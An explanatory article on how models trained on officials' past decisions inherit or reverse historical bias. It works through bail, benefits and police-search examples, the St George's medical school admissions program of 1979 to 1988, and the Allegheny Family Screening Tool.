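# Training AI on officials' past decisions: what it learns and how it inherits historical bias

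## What a model learns from a record of decisions

To train an AI system on officials' past decisions, developers fit a statistical model to files that judges, caseworkers, police officers or admissions staff have already decided. Given the facts in a new file, the model predicts what those officials would have decided. An agency can adopt the prediction as its decision, show it to an official as advice, or compare it with officials' own decisions to find unusual ones. Essay-grading software, for example, is trained to reproduce the marks that human graders gave to earlier essays.

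Training a model on past decisions appeals to agencies partly because nobody has to write down what a correct decision is. This is also the method's weakness, because if officials treated some group unfairly, the training data includes their unfair decisions without marking them as unfair. How much of that unfairness the model reproduces depends on what the developers trained it to predict and on what the files left out.

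### Cases, decisions and outcomes

At a bail hearing, for example, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court's database holds some facts about each defendant, X, such as age, charge and criminal record. It also holds the judge's decision, D, which equals 1 if the judge released the defendant and 0 otherwise. For released defendants, it holds a later outcome, Y, such as whether they missed their court date.

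Developers have to pick one of these columns as the label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. A decision model has D as its label, and an outcome model has Y. Both take in a file and output a number between 0 and 1, but the decision model's number is the chance that a judge would release the defendant, while the outcome model's is the chance that the defendant would miss court.

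The database is also incomplete. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, sets out a framework that includes the missing parts. Judges see things that never reach the file, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. These are U, for "unobservables". Judges also react to things that have little or no bearing on the case, such as their own fatigue, and these make up the noise, ε. A judge's prediction of Y therefore draws on X, U and ε, while a machine's draws on X alone. After predicting Y, the judge makes the decision, D, and may weigh deterrence or retribution as well as risk.

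Unrecorded information is not always easy to distinguish from noise. A judge sees a defendant's demeanour, but the file doesn't record it, and it may or may not be informative about the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi class it as noise. A model fitted to the file can't show whether they are right, because the file contains no data on demeanour. Factors missing from the file can account for much of the variation in decisions. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024), an algorithm given only the pixels of defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions to jail.

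### The average official

Fitting a model means adjusting its internal weights until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels of past cases. A standard measure of closeness is squared loss, which is the squared difference between prediction and label, averaged over all cases.

Consider all the past files with the same recorded facts, and suppose that officials acted (released, approved, searched) in a share p of them. If the model puts out the number q for every such file, its average loss is

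p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, so the loss is smallest when q = p. In the usual notation, the best decision model is E[D | X], the expected value of the decision given the recorded facts. If files reach officials at random, this is the share of officials who would have acted on a case with those recorded facts. (This is only roughly true if the agency steers hard cases to senior staff.) The last term, p(1 − p), is disagreement that more training on the same facts cannot remove, and it is largest where officials split evenly. Real models only approximate p, because few files match exactly and the model has to estimate p from similar ones.

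Nothing in this derivation depends on whether the officials were right. Several quite different things go into D, and the average treats them differently.

| What goes into a decision | Example at a bail hearing | What the decision model does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The law | A charge for which statute rules out release | Keeps it as officials applied it, if the relevant facts are on file |
| The official's prediction | A guess that the defendant will miss court | Keeps the typical guess for such a file |
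| The official's values | How much risk to accept for the sake of liberty | Keeps a blend of strict and lenient |
| Unrecorded information | Remorse, a gang tattoo | Averages over it and cannot apply it to a new case |
| Bias | A stricter standard for one group | Keeps it, if the recorded facts reveal the group |
| Noise | Fatigue, the luck of which judge sat | Averages it away |

The model outputs a single number that combines these factors. A release rate of 40 per cent could come from judges who expect such defendants to abscond, or from judges who think the offence deserves jail time whatever the risk. Because judges pursue aims beyond preventing crime, nobody can infer their predictions from their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

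Bias and noise both make decisions wrong, but averaging many decisions reduces only the noise. Noise is variation between decisions on like cases that has nothing to do with their merits, so across many files the errors in one direction offset those in the other. Bias pushes many decisions in the same direction, so it remains after averaging, and a larger archive only allows it to be measured more precisely. Both occur in courts. Among the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, some find extreme differences between judges in asylum cases despite random assignment, and others find that judges and jurors treat people outside their own group worse.

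Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove the point about bias for a police officer who searches pedestrians when the chance of finding contraband passes some threshold, and who sets a lower threshold for Black pedestrians. Lower that threshold further and more Black pedestrians with any given recorded facts fall above it. The share whom the officer searches goes up or stays level, never down, and the output of a decision model moves with it. The result survives if random noise enters the officer's judgement. This is bias inheritance: the more biased the officials were against a group, the worse the model treats that group. (An outcome model trained on the same searches can show the opposite, bias reversal.)

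Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) write in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a model of past judgements "inherits all of the limitations of human judgment except for inconsistency". This describes bias and noise fairly, but it leaves out that the model decides without information the officials had but did not record.

### A benefits office with invented numbers

Suppose a city gives one-off grants to households at risk of losing their homes. Two hundred people apply, all with the same income and the same rent, half of them born in the country and half abroad. Some bring a landlord's letter threatening eviction, which caseworkers read but don't scan into the file. Every caseworker approves an applicant who has a letter. If an applicant has no letter, the decision depends on the caseworker. Half the caseworkers would approve a native-born applicant, but only a fifth would approve a foreign-born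 applicant with an identical file.

| | Native-born | Foreign-born |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 100 |
| Approved with a letter | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Approved without a letter | 35 of 70 | 14 of 70 |
| Share approved, E[D \| X] | 65% | 44% |

A decision model learns the figures in the bottom row. If the city then automates its decisions and approves every application that scores above 50 per cent, all the native-born applicants get the grant, including the 35 who happened to meet a strict caseworker. This removes the noise caused by differences between caseworkers. But all the foreign-born applicants are refused, including the 30 with eviction letters whom every caseworker would have approved. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grows from 21 percentage points to 100.

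The cut-off can also remove the gap. If caseworkers had approved 25 of the 70 foreign-born applicants without letters instead of 14, that group's score would have been 55 per cent and everyone would have received a grant. But many programmes have a fixed budget and fund the highest scores first, so a gap of any size puts the lower-scoring group last. With money for 109 grants, the number caseworkers actually made, the city would fund all 100 native-born applicants and only nine foreign-born applicants. The rule that turns scores into decisions therefore matters about as much as the model.

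### Why deleting race or sex leaves proxies behind

Deleting place of birth from the files and retraining the model would remove the disparity if income and rent were the only other facts, because every applicant would then score 54.5 per cent. But files usually contain more. Suppose they also hold a postcode, that nine in ten of the foreign-born applicants live in the south of the city and nine in ten of the native-born in the north, and that caseworkers ignore postcodes. The retrained model gives southern files a score of about 46 per cent and northern files about 63. At the same cut-off, it refuses the 90 foreign-born applicants, out of 100, who live in the south, along with the ten native-born applicants who live there.

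The postcode here is a proxy, a recorded fact that reveals group membership without naming it. The caseworkers never used it, but the model learns to use it because it helps predict their decisions. Rambachan and Roth note that removing group membership from the data changes nothing if the remaining facts identify the group perfectly. If they identify it imperfectly, more bias among officials can widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on whom the extra bias affects.

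Deleting the proxies as well is hard because many of them carry legitimate information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of age. Risk assessment tools in American courts omit race but generally include age, and Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones.

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) argues that blindness to race can itself do harm. Mayson worked as a public defender in New Orleans, where, by her account, police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things but hardly ever arrested white men for them. Three past arrests therefore meant little on a Black man's record but a good deal on a white man's. An algorithm without access to race gives both men the same score, which overstates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. Mayson writes about predicting future arrests, but she also makes a more general argument that applies equally to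 decision models. If the outcome being predicted correlates with race, the facts that predict it will too, and removing that correlation makes the prediction less accurate.

### Why developers copy decisions, and what else they could do

Developers train models on past decisions mainly because those decisions are available. Every closed file contains a decision, but far fewer contain a correct answer, and for some questions, such as who deserved a university place, no later event would supply one. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that organisations already hold many records of human decisions, while fresh assessments from experts cost money. There is also a historical reason. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes the expert systems of a few decades ago, whose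 builders tried to encode specialists' reasoning step by step. These attempts failed partly because people cannot always explain how they reason. Training on examples of what people decided avoids this problem.

A model trained on past decisions also learns the mistakes in them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency* does not treat such decisions as a gold standard, because some judgments, such as whether a child is at risk of maltreatment, are very hard for experts and they often get them wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of medical scans that may contain signs of disease that software could detect but doctors cannot. The doctors will have marked these scans as healthy, and a model trained on their readings will do the same.

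Wang and colleagues use college admissions to illustrate the two main alternatives to training a model on officials' past decisions. A college could predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the highest predicted grades. Or it could write a rule, for instance that anyone with a test score above a certain line and at least one extracurricular activity gets in.

Predicting grades requires an outcome model, and outcome models face the problem of selective labels, which means that the outcome is known only for people who received a certain decision. The college knows the grades only of students it admitted, and the court knows who missed a hearing only among defendants it released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the problem as wanting P(Y | X) but estimating P(Y | X, D = 1),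 where Y is the outcome, X is the recorded facts, and D = 1 marks the decision that lets the outcome be observed. If judges jailed people partly for reasons outside the file, jailed defendants differ in those reasons from released defendants with the same recorded facts, and may not have behaved as the released ones did.

The problem also affects testing. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values for cases where the official saw more than the file contains. Getting a single figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, selection was unrelated to the outcome.

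Noise in officials' decisions helps here. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) models résumé screening and finds that algorithms can remove the bias in their training data only if the human decisions were noisy enough. Inconsistent screeners let through some candidates whom their colleagues would have rejected, which produces something close to an experiment. A decision model can be trained without this inconsistency because D exists for everyone.

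Written rules don't use training data, but somebody has to foresee every relevant fact. The textbook chapter describes an automated system that determined whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field on the form was for foot problems, and an assessor entered that a certain person had none because the person was an amputee. A caseworker with discretion would have corrected this quickly, but a decision model might well miss it if it had only the same form, because most people listed as having no foot problems are not amputees.

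### Four questions for any such system

Anyone who wants to know what a particular system has learned from past decisions can start by asking four things.

1. What was the label? The answer is less obvious than it looks, because some outcomes are decisions in disguise. Mayson shows that most tools sold as predicting crime in fact predict arrest, which is something police officers do. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, yet police have arrested Black people for it far more often, and a model trained on those arrests will project the difference forward. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past, and concludes that the choice of what to predict matters more for racial equality than the choice of inputs.

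2. What did the officials know that the file leaves out? If they relied mostly on recorded facts, the model can come close to reproducing their judgement. If the eviction letter decided the case, it cannot.

3. Were the errors shared? Scattered mistakes wash out, and the model may then be steadier than any one official. Mistakes common to the whole office survive, and so does a standard that everyone once applied and the law has since dropped, which is how lock-in begins.

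4. Did the output return as data? Once an agency acts on a model's scores, those scores influence the files on which the next version trains. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalises one such feedback loop. A lender publishes a model, grants loans to applicants above a threshold, and sees repayment only for them; the policy may meanwhile change how people behave. With a decision model the loop can be tighter still. If caseworkers follow its advice, their next thousand decisions are partly its own earlier output, and the database will list them as the caseworkers' own.

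## A London medical school's admissions program, 1979 to 1988

An early system built to copy past decisions screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London. The school received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places. Staff rejected about three quarters of applicants from their forms alone, interviewed the rest and made offers to roughly 70 per cent of those they met, according to *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* by Lowry and Macpherson (1988).

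Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the staff who read the forms. He found the work slow and thought a computer could do it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. He also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. Franglen watched what the selectors decided over several years and adjusted his program to match, according to a report by the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that later investigated the school. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) quotes the report.

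In 1979 the program and the human assessors both graded that year's applicants. Their grades had a correlation of 90 to 95 per cent, and the school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

### Points for race and sex

The national application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from each applicant's surname and place of birth, and classed the applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". A clerk may have done this while typing in the form. Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, later wrote on his blog that he remembered seeing questions about gender and ethnicity on the screen. The postcode in the benefits example above became a proxy without anyone intending it, whereas the St George's program had a field for race, which the school filled in partly from surnames.

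According to IEEE Spectrum, the Commission found that a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score and that being a woman added three on average. Higher scores made an interview less likely. Joe Collier saw both penalties applied in November 1986, while a junior administrator, William Evans, was processing applications. Collier asked him to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, and the score was 19. When he asked for the same applicant to be entered as a non-white woman, the score rose to 37. Evans explained that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second.

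The 18-point difference is the sum of the two penalties, 15 and three. Academic merit cannot explain any of it, because everything else on the form stayed the same. IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as deductions, but on Collier's account the program must have added them.

Lowry and Macpherson report the Commission's estimate that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. That is 3 per cent of applicants, but it equals about 12 per cent of the 500 or so interviews. If those 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 40 of them would have received offers. Lowry and Macpherson's figure includes people rejected for their sex, whereas *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports up to 60 non-Caucasian applicants in a single year.

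### How the program came to light

People inside the school had known about the weights for years. By Collier's account, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his line manager told him that such "matters should be kept confidential", partly so that Collier would not hear of them. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review in which staff noticed that names and birthplaces affected the scores. Franglen assured them that these rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The school's defence, as Younge reports it, is hard to reconcile with these two accounts. The school said that it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that nobody had raised the point when it reviewed the program.

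Collier had also been asking how the school selected students. He had noticed a handwritten number on application forms and had written four letters to the dean about selection. The dean told him in a corridor that Collier would not understand the computer program. After the demonstration in Evans's office, Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, reported the school to the Commission. Lowry and Macpherson say the Commission received the complaint in December.

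The Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a government minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had changed its procedures (Hansard, 1988). The Commission could have served the school with a formal notice under the Race Relations Act but chose not to. The school scrapped the program, tried to trace people who might have suffered from it, and offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

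### Why agreement with the panel proved so little

The 1979 trial measured how closely the program's grades correlated with the panel's. It could not show whether the panel's grades were any good, and it was a poor way to detect discrimination, because a large penalty against a small group hardly changes the correlation.

Suppose one panel grades applicants on merit alone. A second panel gives the same grades, except that it takes d standard deviations off the grade of everyone in a minority that makes up a share m of applicants. (The standard deviation measures how widely grades are spread; on a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) If merit is distributed in the same way in both groups, the correlation between the two panels' grades is

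1 / √(1 + m(1 − m)d²).

With a minority of one in ten and a penalty of one standard deviation, this comes to 0.96. But if grades follow a bell curve and each panel interviews its top quarter, the panel without the penalty interviews 25 per cent of the minority and the panel with it only about 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, since nobody recorded how many minority applicants St George's had, but they show that a program with no racial penalty could have matched a heavily biased panel about as well as Franglen's program matched the real one.

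IEEE Spectrum describes the 90 to 95 per cent as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed, rather than as a correlation. If so, the result is less impressive than it sounds, because the panel turned down three-quarters of applicants on paper, and a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with it 75 per cent of the time. Removing the discrimination would have changed few decisions. If 60 more people got interviews and 60 others lost theirs, 120 decisions in 2,000 would have changed, or 6 per cent.

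Those few decisions still matter to someone tuning a program to agree with the panel. If the panel marks a group down, a program that does the same will match its decisions slightly better, and the person tuning it will see that as progress. According to Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, Franglen included the negative weights to make the program's decisions resemble earlier human ones.

Lowry and Macpherson instead concluded from the correlation that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. They are probably right, but the correlation is weak evidence. By the formula above, an unbiased panel could also have had a correlation of 0.96 with a program that penalised minorities. Franglen's way of working is stronger evidence, since he had little reason to add a penalty for race unless it made the program agree more closely with the selectors. When Collier confronted him,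 he replied, "It used to be worse". He may have meant the human selectors or an earlier version of the program.

The program's one change was probably to apply the penalty to every applicant with a foreign name. As in the automated benefits office, applicants could no longer avoid it by happening to get a lenient reader.

### Franglen tuned the program by hand

Many later accounts describe the program as machine learning. In *Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem*, Buckley (2016) writes that the school "trained" it on previous years' admissions and that it "had learnt to discriminate". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls the old admission files its training data. The AI Incident Database, an online catalogue of failures, lists the program as an AI system in *Incident 43*.

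The Commission describes Franglen comparing his program with his colleagues' decisions and changing the program where they differed. He may also have used statistics, since he mentioned data on earlier admissions. But Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the programmer added gender and ethnicity consciously, whereas systems today often find correlations in the data automatically.

It made little difference to applicants that a person, rather than an optimisation procedure, adjusted the program's weights. Either way, a program that closely matches the selectors' past decisions will treat people roughly as the selectors did. The distinction matters more for deciding who was responsible. Somebody at St George's had to create a field for race and choose how many points it was worth. A modern model trained on the same decisions, with surnames and birthplaces as inputs, could arrive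 at a similar penalty without anyone choosing it. The penalty might also be spread over thousands of weights, so that nobody could find it by reading them.

Collier's test would still work on such a model. He changed two answers, left the rest alone and compared the scores, which did not require reading any code. With a model that took in surnames instead of a race field, a tester would change the surname.

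### The program as evidence

Before they reported their own school, Burke and Collier studied others, and in a 1986 paper they accused several London medical schools of racial and sexual discrimination in choosing students. They had gone through enrolment details, names and photographs, starting with students who sat their final examinations in June 1982, according to Camden New Journal's *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*. They thought the low numbers they found were too consistent to be due to chance.

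Counts like these leave room for other explanations. John Wrench, a researcher on ethnic relations, writes in a seminar collection edited by Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks (1993), *Access of ethnic minorities to higher education in Britain*, that admissions statistics can show that a group is under-represented, but not how much of the gap comes from prejudice among the people who make the decisions. He cites St George's as one of the rare cases where an investigator could prove such prejudice. An investigator could find the 15-point penalty for a surname written into the program, and could run the program as often as needed. A human selector doesn't write down such a penalty, and would notice if the same form came back with a different name.

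According to IEEE Spectrum, St George's was caught only because it had put its biases into a program. A Commission spokesperson told a newspaper at the time, in a passage that Buckley reproduces, that there was no reason to believe the school's selectors were more discriminatory than those elsewhere. A later national study, *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, supports this. Minority applicants did significantly less well at 12 of the 28 British medical schools, and having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors at other schools were also judging race by surname.

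So few people looked at the written rules that they were of little use as evidence. According to Lowry and Macpherson, the Commission's main criticisms included that many staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did know failed to report the bias. It recommended that everyone involved in computer-assisted selection should have a duty to find out what the program does, and that no one should have sole charge of any stage.

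### A higher share of minority students than most

St George's admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. This doesn't rule out discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson note that the share of minority students is hard to interpret without knowing their share of applicants, which nobody had recorded. A figure of 12 per cent would be high if minorities made up 8 per cent of applicants, but low if they made up 25 per cent.

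British universities fill their remaining places after the summer exam results through a process called clearing. Younge reports that 37 per cent of the non-Caucasian students got in this way, compared with 11 per cent of the Caucasian students. Many minority applicants therefore got the grades but entered late. Their presence made the student body look diverse, which helped to hide what was happening at the first stage of admissions. It also suggests that the screening had been turning away people who were well able to qualify.

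The comparison with Westminster also does not prove that other schools discriminated more, because they may have had fewer minority applicants. Lowry and Macpherson found the figures "more worrying than reassuring" because they raised the question of what was happening at other schools.

To answer that question, someone had to record applicants' race. The Commission recommended adding it to the national application form, and Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that minorities should have to identify themselves for their own protection. The universities' admissions service began collecting the data in 1990. Paul Taylor, another contributor to Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks's collection, cites figures showing that, in the period after the inquiry, 58 per cent of white applicants to medical schools got places, compared with 38 per cent of Asian and 16 per cent of Black applicants. These rates are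 not adjusted for exam grades, which differed between the groups. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* compared applicants with equivalent predicted grades and found that medical schools still made fewer offers to those from minorities, although the disadvantage had shrunk since 1986.

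## Police searches in New York: how the choice of label decides the result

Franglen tuned his program at St George's to match the selectors' decisions, and it reproduced their penalty for race. A model trained on what happened after the decisions can instead favour the group that officials treated worst. Rambachan and Roth work out when each happens, using the example of police who search pedestrians for contraband.

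### An officer with two thresholds

As with the bail hearing, X stands for the recorded facts, which are age, sex and the place of the stop. U stands for what officers see but nobody records, such as nervous behaviour. Race, R, is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones, and the outcome, Y, is 1 if the pedestrian is carrying contraband. Officers use everything they see to estimate the pedestrian's risk, which is the probability that the pedestrian is carrying contraband, E[Y | X, U, R].

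Finding contraband is worth 1 to an officer, and each search has a cost, c. A biased officer also gains an extra τ from searching a Black pedestrian. A search is worthwhile if the risk, plus τ where it applies, at least covers the cost. The officer therefore searches if

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR.

With c at 0.3 and τ at 0.1, for example, the officer searches white pedestrians whose risk is at least 30 per cent and Black pedestrians whose risk is at least 20 per cent. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, but τ could reflect a mistaken belief instead of dislike, or the officer could expect fewer consequences from searching people who are less likely to complain.

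Suppose the police force now trains a model on these officers' records. The model can use X and R but not U, and the developers have three labels to choose from:

- whether officers found contraband (Y), using only the people they searched;
- whether officers searched the person (S), using everyone they stopped;
- whether officers searched the person and found contraband (Y × S), using everyone, with a 0 for people they did not search.

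Training on Y gives an outcome model, and training on S gives a decision model. Training on Y × S gives a hybrid, called the searched-and-found model here.

### What more bias does to each model

Black pedestrians with the same recorded facts differ in risk because of U. The officer searches those whose risk is above the threshold, c − τ. A more biased officer has a lower threshold, and so searches everyone a less biased officer would search, along with some people of lower risk.

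The outcome model learns the average risk of the people searched. When bias against Black pedestrians increases, any who are searched as a result have a lower risk than those already searched, so the group's average falls, or stays the same if the extra bias adds nobody. White pedestrians' scores do not change, because τ does not affect their threshold. This fall in Black pedestrians' scores relative to white pedestrians' as bias increases is called bias reversal. If τ is as large as c, the officer searches every Black pedestrian, and the model learns their true average risk. With less bias, the model overestimates their risk, because officers picked out the people who looked suspicious.

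The decision model learns what share of the line the officer searches, which gives the bias inheritance described earlier.

The searched-and-found model learns the number of finds per person in the line, including people the police did not search. More bias leads to more searches, which can add finds but cannot remove any, so this number also rises or stays level, and the model inherits the bias. The number equals the search rate multiplied by the success rate of searches. More bias lowers the success rate, but never by enough to outweigh the increase in searches.

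The searched-and-found label treats people whom police didn't search as if they had been carrying nothing. Rambachan and Roth note that some medical applications fill in missing outcomes the same way, in effect counting untested patients as healthy. Arrest records have the same flaw when developers use them to measure crime, as in Mayson's marijuana example.

### Two groups with the same risk

Suppose officers stop 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, and the recorded facts about these people differ only by group. In each group, 50 people have a risk of 0.1 and 50 have a risk of 0.5. Only the officers can tell who has which risk. The cost of a search is 0.3, and τ is 0 for group A and 0.25 for group B.

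The threshold for group A is 0.3, so officers search the 50 higher-risk people and can expect to find contraband on 25 of them. For group B it is 0.05, so they search all 100 people and can expect to find contraband on 30.

| Model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model (found, among those searched) | 25/50 = 0.5 | 30/100 = 0.3 |
| Decision model (searched) | 50/100 = 0.5 | 100/100 = 1.0 |
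| Searched-and-found model | 25/100 = 0.25 | 30/100 = 0.3 |
| True average risk | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The groups are equally risky, but the outcome model rates group A as riskier, while the other two models rate group B as riskier. A bias τ below 0.2 would have had no effect. Nobody's risk lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the officers would have searched the same 50 people in group B as they would have with no bias, and each model would have given both groups the same score.

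### Why reversal is not accuracy or fairness

The outcome model is right about group B only because the officers searched everyone in it. It scores group A 0.2 too high. Suppose the force can search 100 of the next 200 pedestrians and picks those with the highest scores. With the outcome model, it would search all of group A. With either of the other models, it would search all of group B. In each case it would expect 30 finds, the same as from searching 100 people at random. Unbiased officers could use what they see to search the 50 higher-risk people in each group, and would expect 50 finds.

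In other settings, reversal makes the model less accurate about the group that officials mistreat. Rambachan and Roth show this with a hiring manager who holds Black applicants to a higher standard, so those hired tend to be stronger in ways not recorded in their files. An outcome model trained on employees' productivity therefore overestimates Black applicants' productivity, and the overestimate grows with the manager's bias. With police searches, more bias against a group also makes the model's scores for that group more favourable, but it brings them closer to the truth.

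In the hiring example, the effect is reversed if a manager sets a lower bar for a group to help it. The people hired from that group will be weaker on average in qualities the file doesn't record, so the outcome model will give lower scores to later applicants from the group.

Reversal does not compensate for past bias either. In the example, people in group A unfairly get a higher risk score than equally risky people in group B. Group B's scores are lower because officers searched 50 low-risk people in that group whom they would not have searched had they belonged to group A. Giving later pedestrians a lower score does not help those 50 people.

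Rambachan and Roth's theorem compares a group's scores under more biased and less biased officers. It doesn't predict which group will have the higher score, and Rambachan and Roth do not say whether any of these models is fair. They do conclude that if an outcome model is unfair to Black pedestrians when it learns from biased officers, it would be at least as unfair if it had learned from unbiased ones, because it would give Black pedestrians the same or higher scores.

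### The simulation on stop-and-frisk records

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, under which police could stop, question and search people on the street. The data cover over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. The simulation used only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people.

For X, Rambachan and Roth used the person's age, gender and build and the time and location of the stop. They treated the officer's recorded reason for the stop as U, so it was available to the simulated officer but not to the models. A recorded reason might be that the person was carrying a suspicious object or seemed to be dealing drugs.

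They kept only the stops that led to a search, since contraband is known only for those, and split them randomly into two parts. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to one part to estimate each person's risk from X, R and U. They then applied it to the other part and set a risk threshold for each race. They treated anyone whose estimated risk fell below the threshold as if the police had let them go without a search. They trained the three models on what remained, leaving out the officers' reasons.

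The researchers varied the bias by moving the two thresholds apart while keeping the total number of searches at half the sample. The share of searches that were of Black people ranged from 80 to 95 per cent. At each level of bias, they counted the Black people each model placed in the top half of predicted risk. As the bias increased, this number fell for the outcome model and rose for the decision model and the searched-and-found model, as the theorems predict.

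This shows that the effects appear in real records with an ordinary statistical method. It is weaker evidence about real officers, because the simulated officer was designed to follow the theory. It uses a threshold to decide whom to search, and it weighs the reasons for each stop as well as a regression can. The sample also includes only people whom New York's police chose to search, which happened in about one stop in eleven, so any bias in those choices was already in the data before the simulation added its own.

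### When an outcome model inherits bias after all

The theorem on reversal assumes that officers record outcomes correctly. Rambachan and Roth point out that this assumption fails if officers plant evidence on Black pedestrians or ignore evidence against white ones. In the example above, suppose officers let off two in every five members of group A whom they catch, and record that they found nothing. The recorded success rate for group A falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the outcome model gives both groups the same score. If officers let off a larger share, the model rates group B as the greater risk.

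Reversal also requires officers to use their unrecorded information well. If they cannot tell high-risk people from low-risk ones and search half of group A at random, the outcome model learns 0.3 for both groups and there is no reversal. If they go by misleading signs and search the low-risk half of group A, the model learns 0.1 for group A and 0.3 for group B, so it inherits the bias. Rambachan and Roth prove that reversal still occurs when officers' estimates contain random errors, provided the errors are unrelated to a person's actual risk and follow a well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve. But they caution that the results may differ if officers rely on stereotypes or judge one group less accurately than another.

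Finally, the model needs data that includes race or allows it to be inferred. If the developers remove the group from the example and nothing else in the data reveals it, the outcome model gives everyone the same score, 55 finds in 150 searches, or about 0.37. That score would have been 0.5 if the officers had been unbiased, so their bias against group B lowers both groups' scores equally.

Real files contain proxies for race, which make the effect harder to predict. Rambachan and Roth give the example of a recorded trait that nearly all white pedestrians have and nearly all Black pedestrians lack. If officers direct the extra searches at the few Black pedestrians who have the trait, those searches mostly change white people's scores. The theorem also covers only models whose developers don't try to correct for how officers chose whom to search.

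### A live case: the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

An officer searching for contraband either finds it or does not, but in child protection the outcome is usually another official's decision. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse, so the tool does not affect those cases. The tool uses county records about everyone in the report, including their contacts with child protection, the courts and the jail, to produce a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16, the system defaults to an investigation, but a supervisor can override it.

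The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The label is narrower, since the model predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The department (2024) says it dropped this label because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

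Removal is a better sign of serious harm than a second phone call, but it still depends on what caseworkers and judges decide. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, objects that the tool "predicts future agency actions".

The developers trained the tool on families that the county had investigated, just as the outcome model above is trained on people whom officers searched. Bias could therefore push Black families' scores in either direction. If screeners used to investigate Black families on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would have ended in removal, which would have lowered the scores. The scores would have been higher if caseworkers and judges removed Black children more readily.

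Some evidence from Michigan suggests the second effect is stronger. Baron and colleagues, whose work Rittenhouse and colleagues cite, found that calls about Black children were 55 per cent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 per cent of this disparity. If Allegheny is similar, most of the bias lies outside the screeners' decisions, and much of it could be in the removals used as the label.

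Some of the tool's inputs are proxies for race, which is not itself an input. The ACLU found that 27 per cent of reports on Black households involved someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9 per cent for other households. Retraining the model without the probation data hardly affected its accuracy, which went from 0.739 to 0.737 on a common measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the county's test data, 33 per cent of Black households and 20 per cent of others would have been labelled high risk. This gap doesn't prove that the scores are biased, since poverty raises the risk of maltreatment and Black families are more often poor.

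### What the evaluations found

Most published evaluations nevertheless find that racial gaps narrowed after the county began using the tool. Before 2016, screeners sent an investigator 10.9 percentage points more often for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. They also estimate that it cut the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or about half, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Two of the three researchers built the tool.

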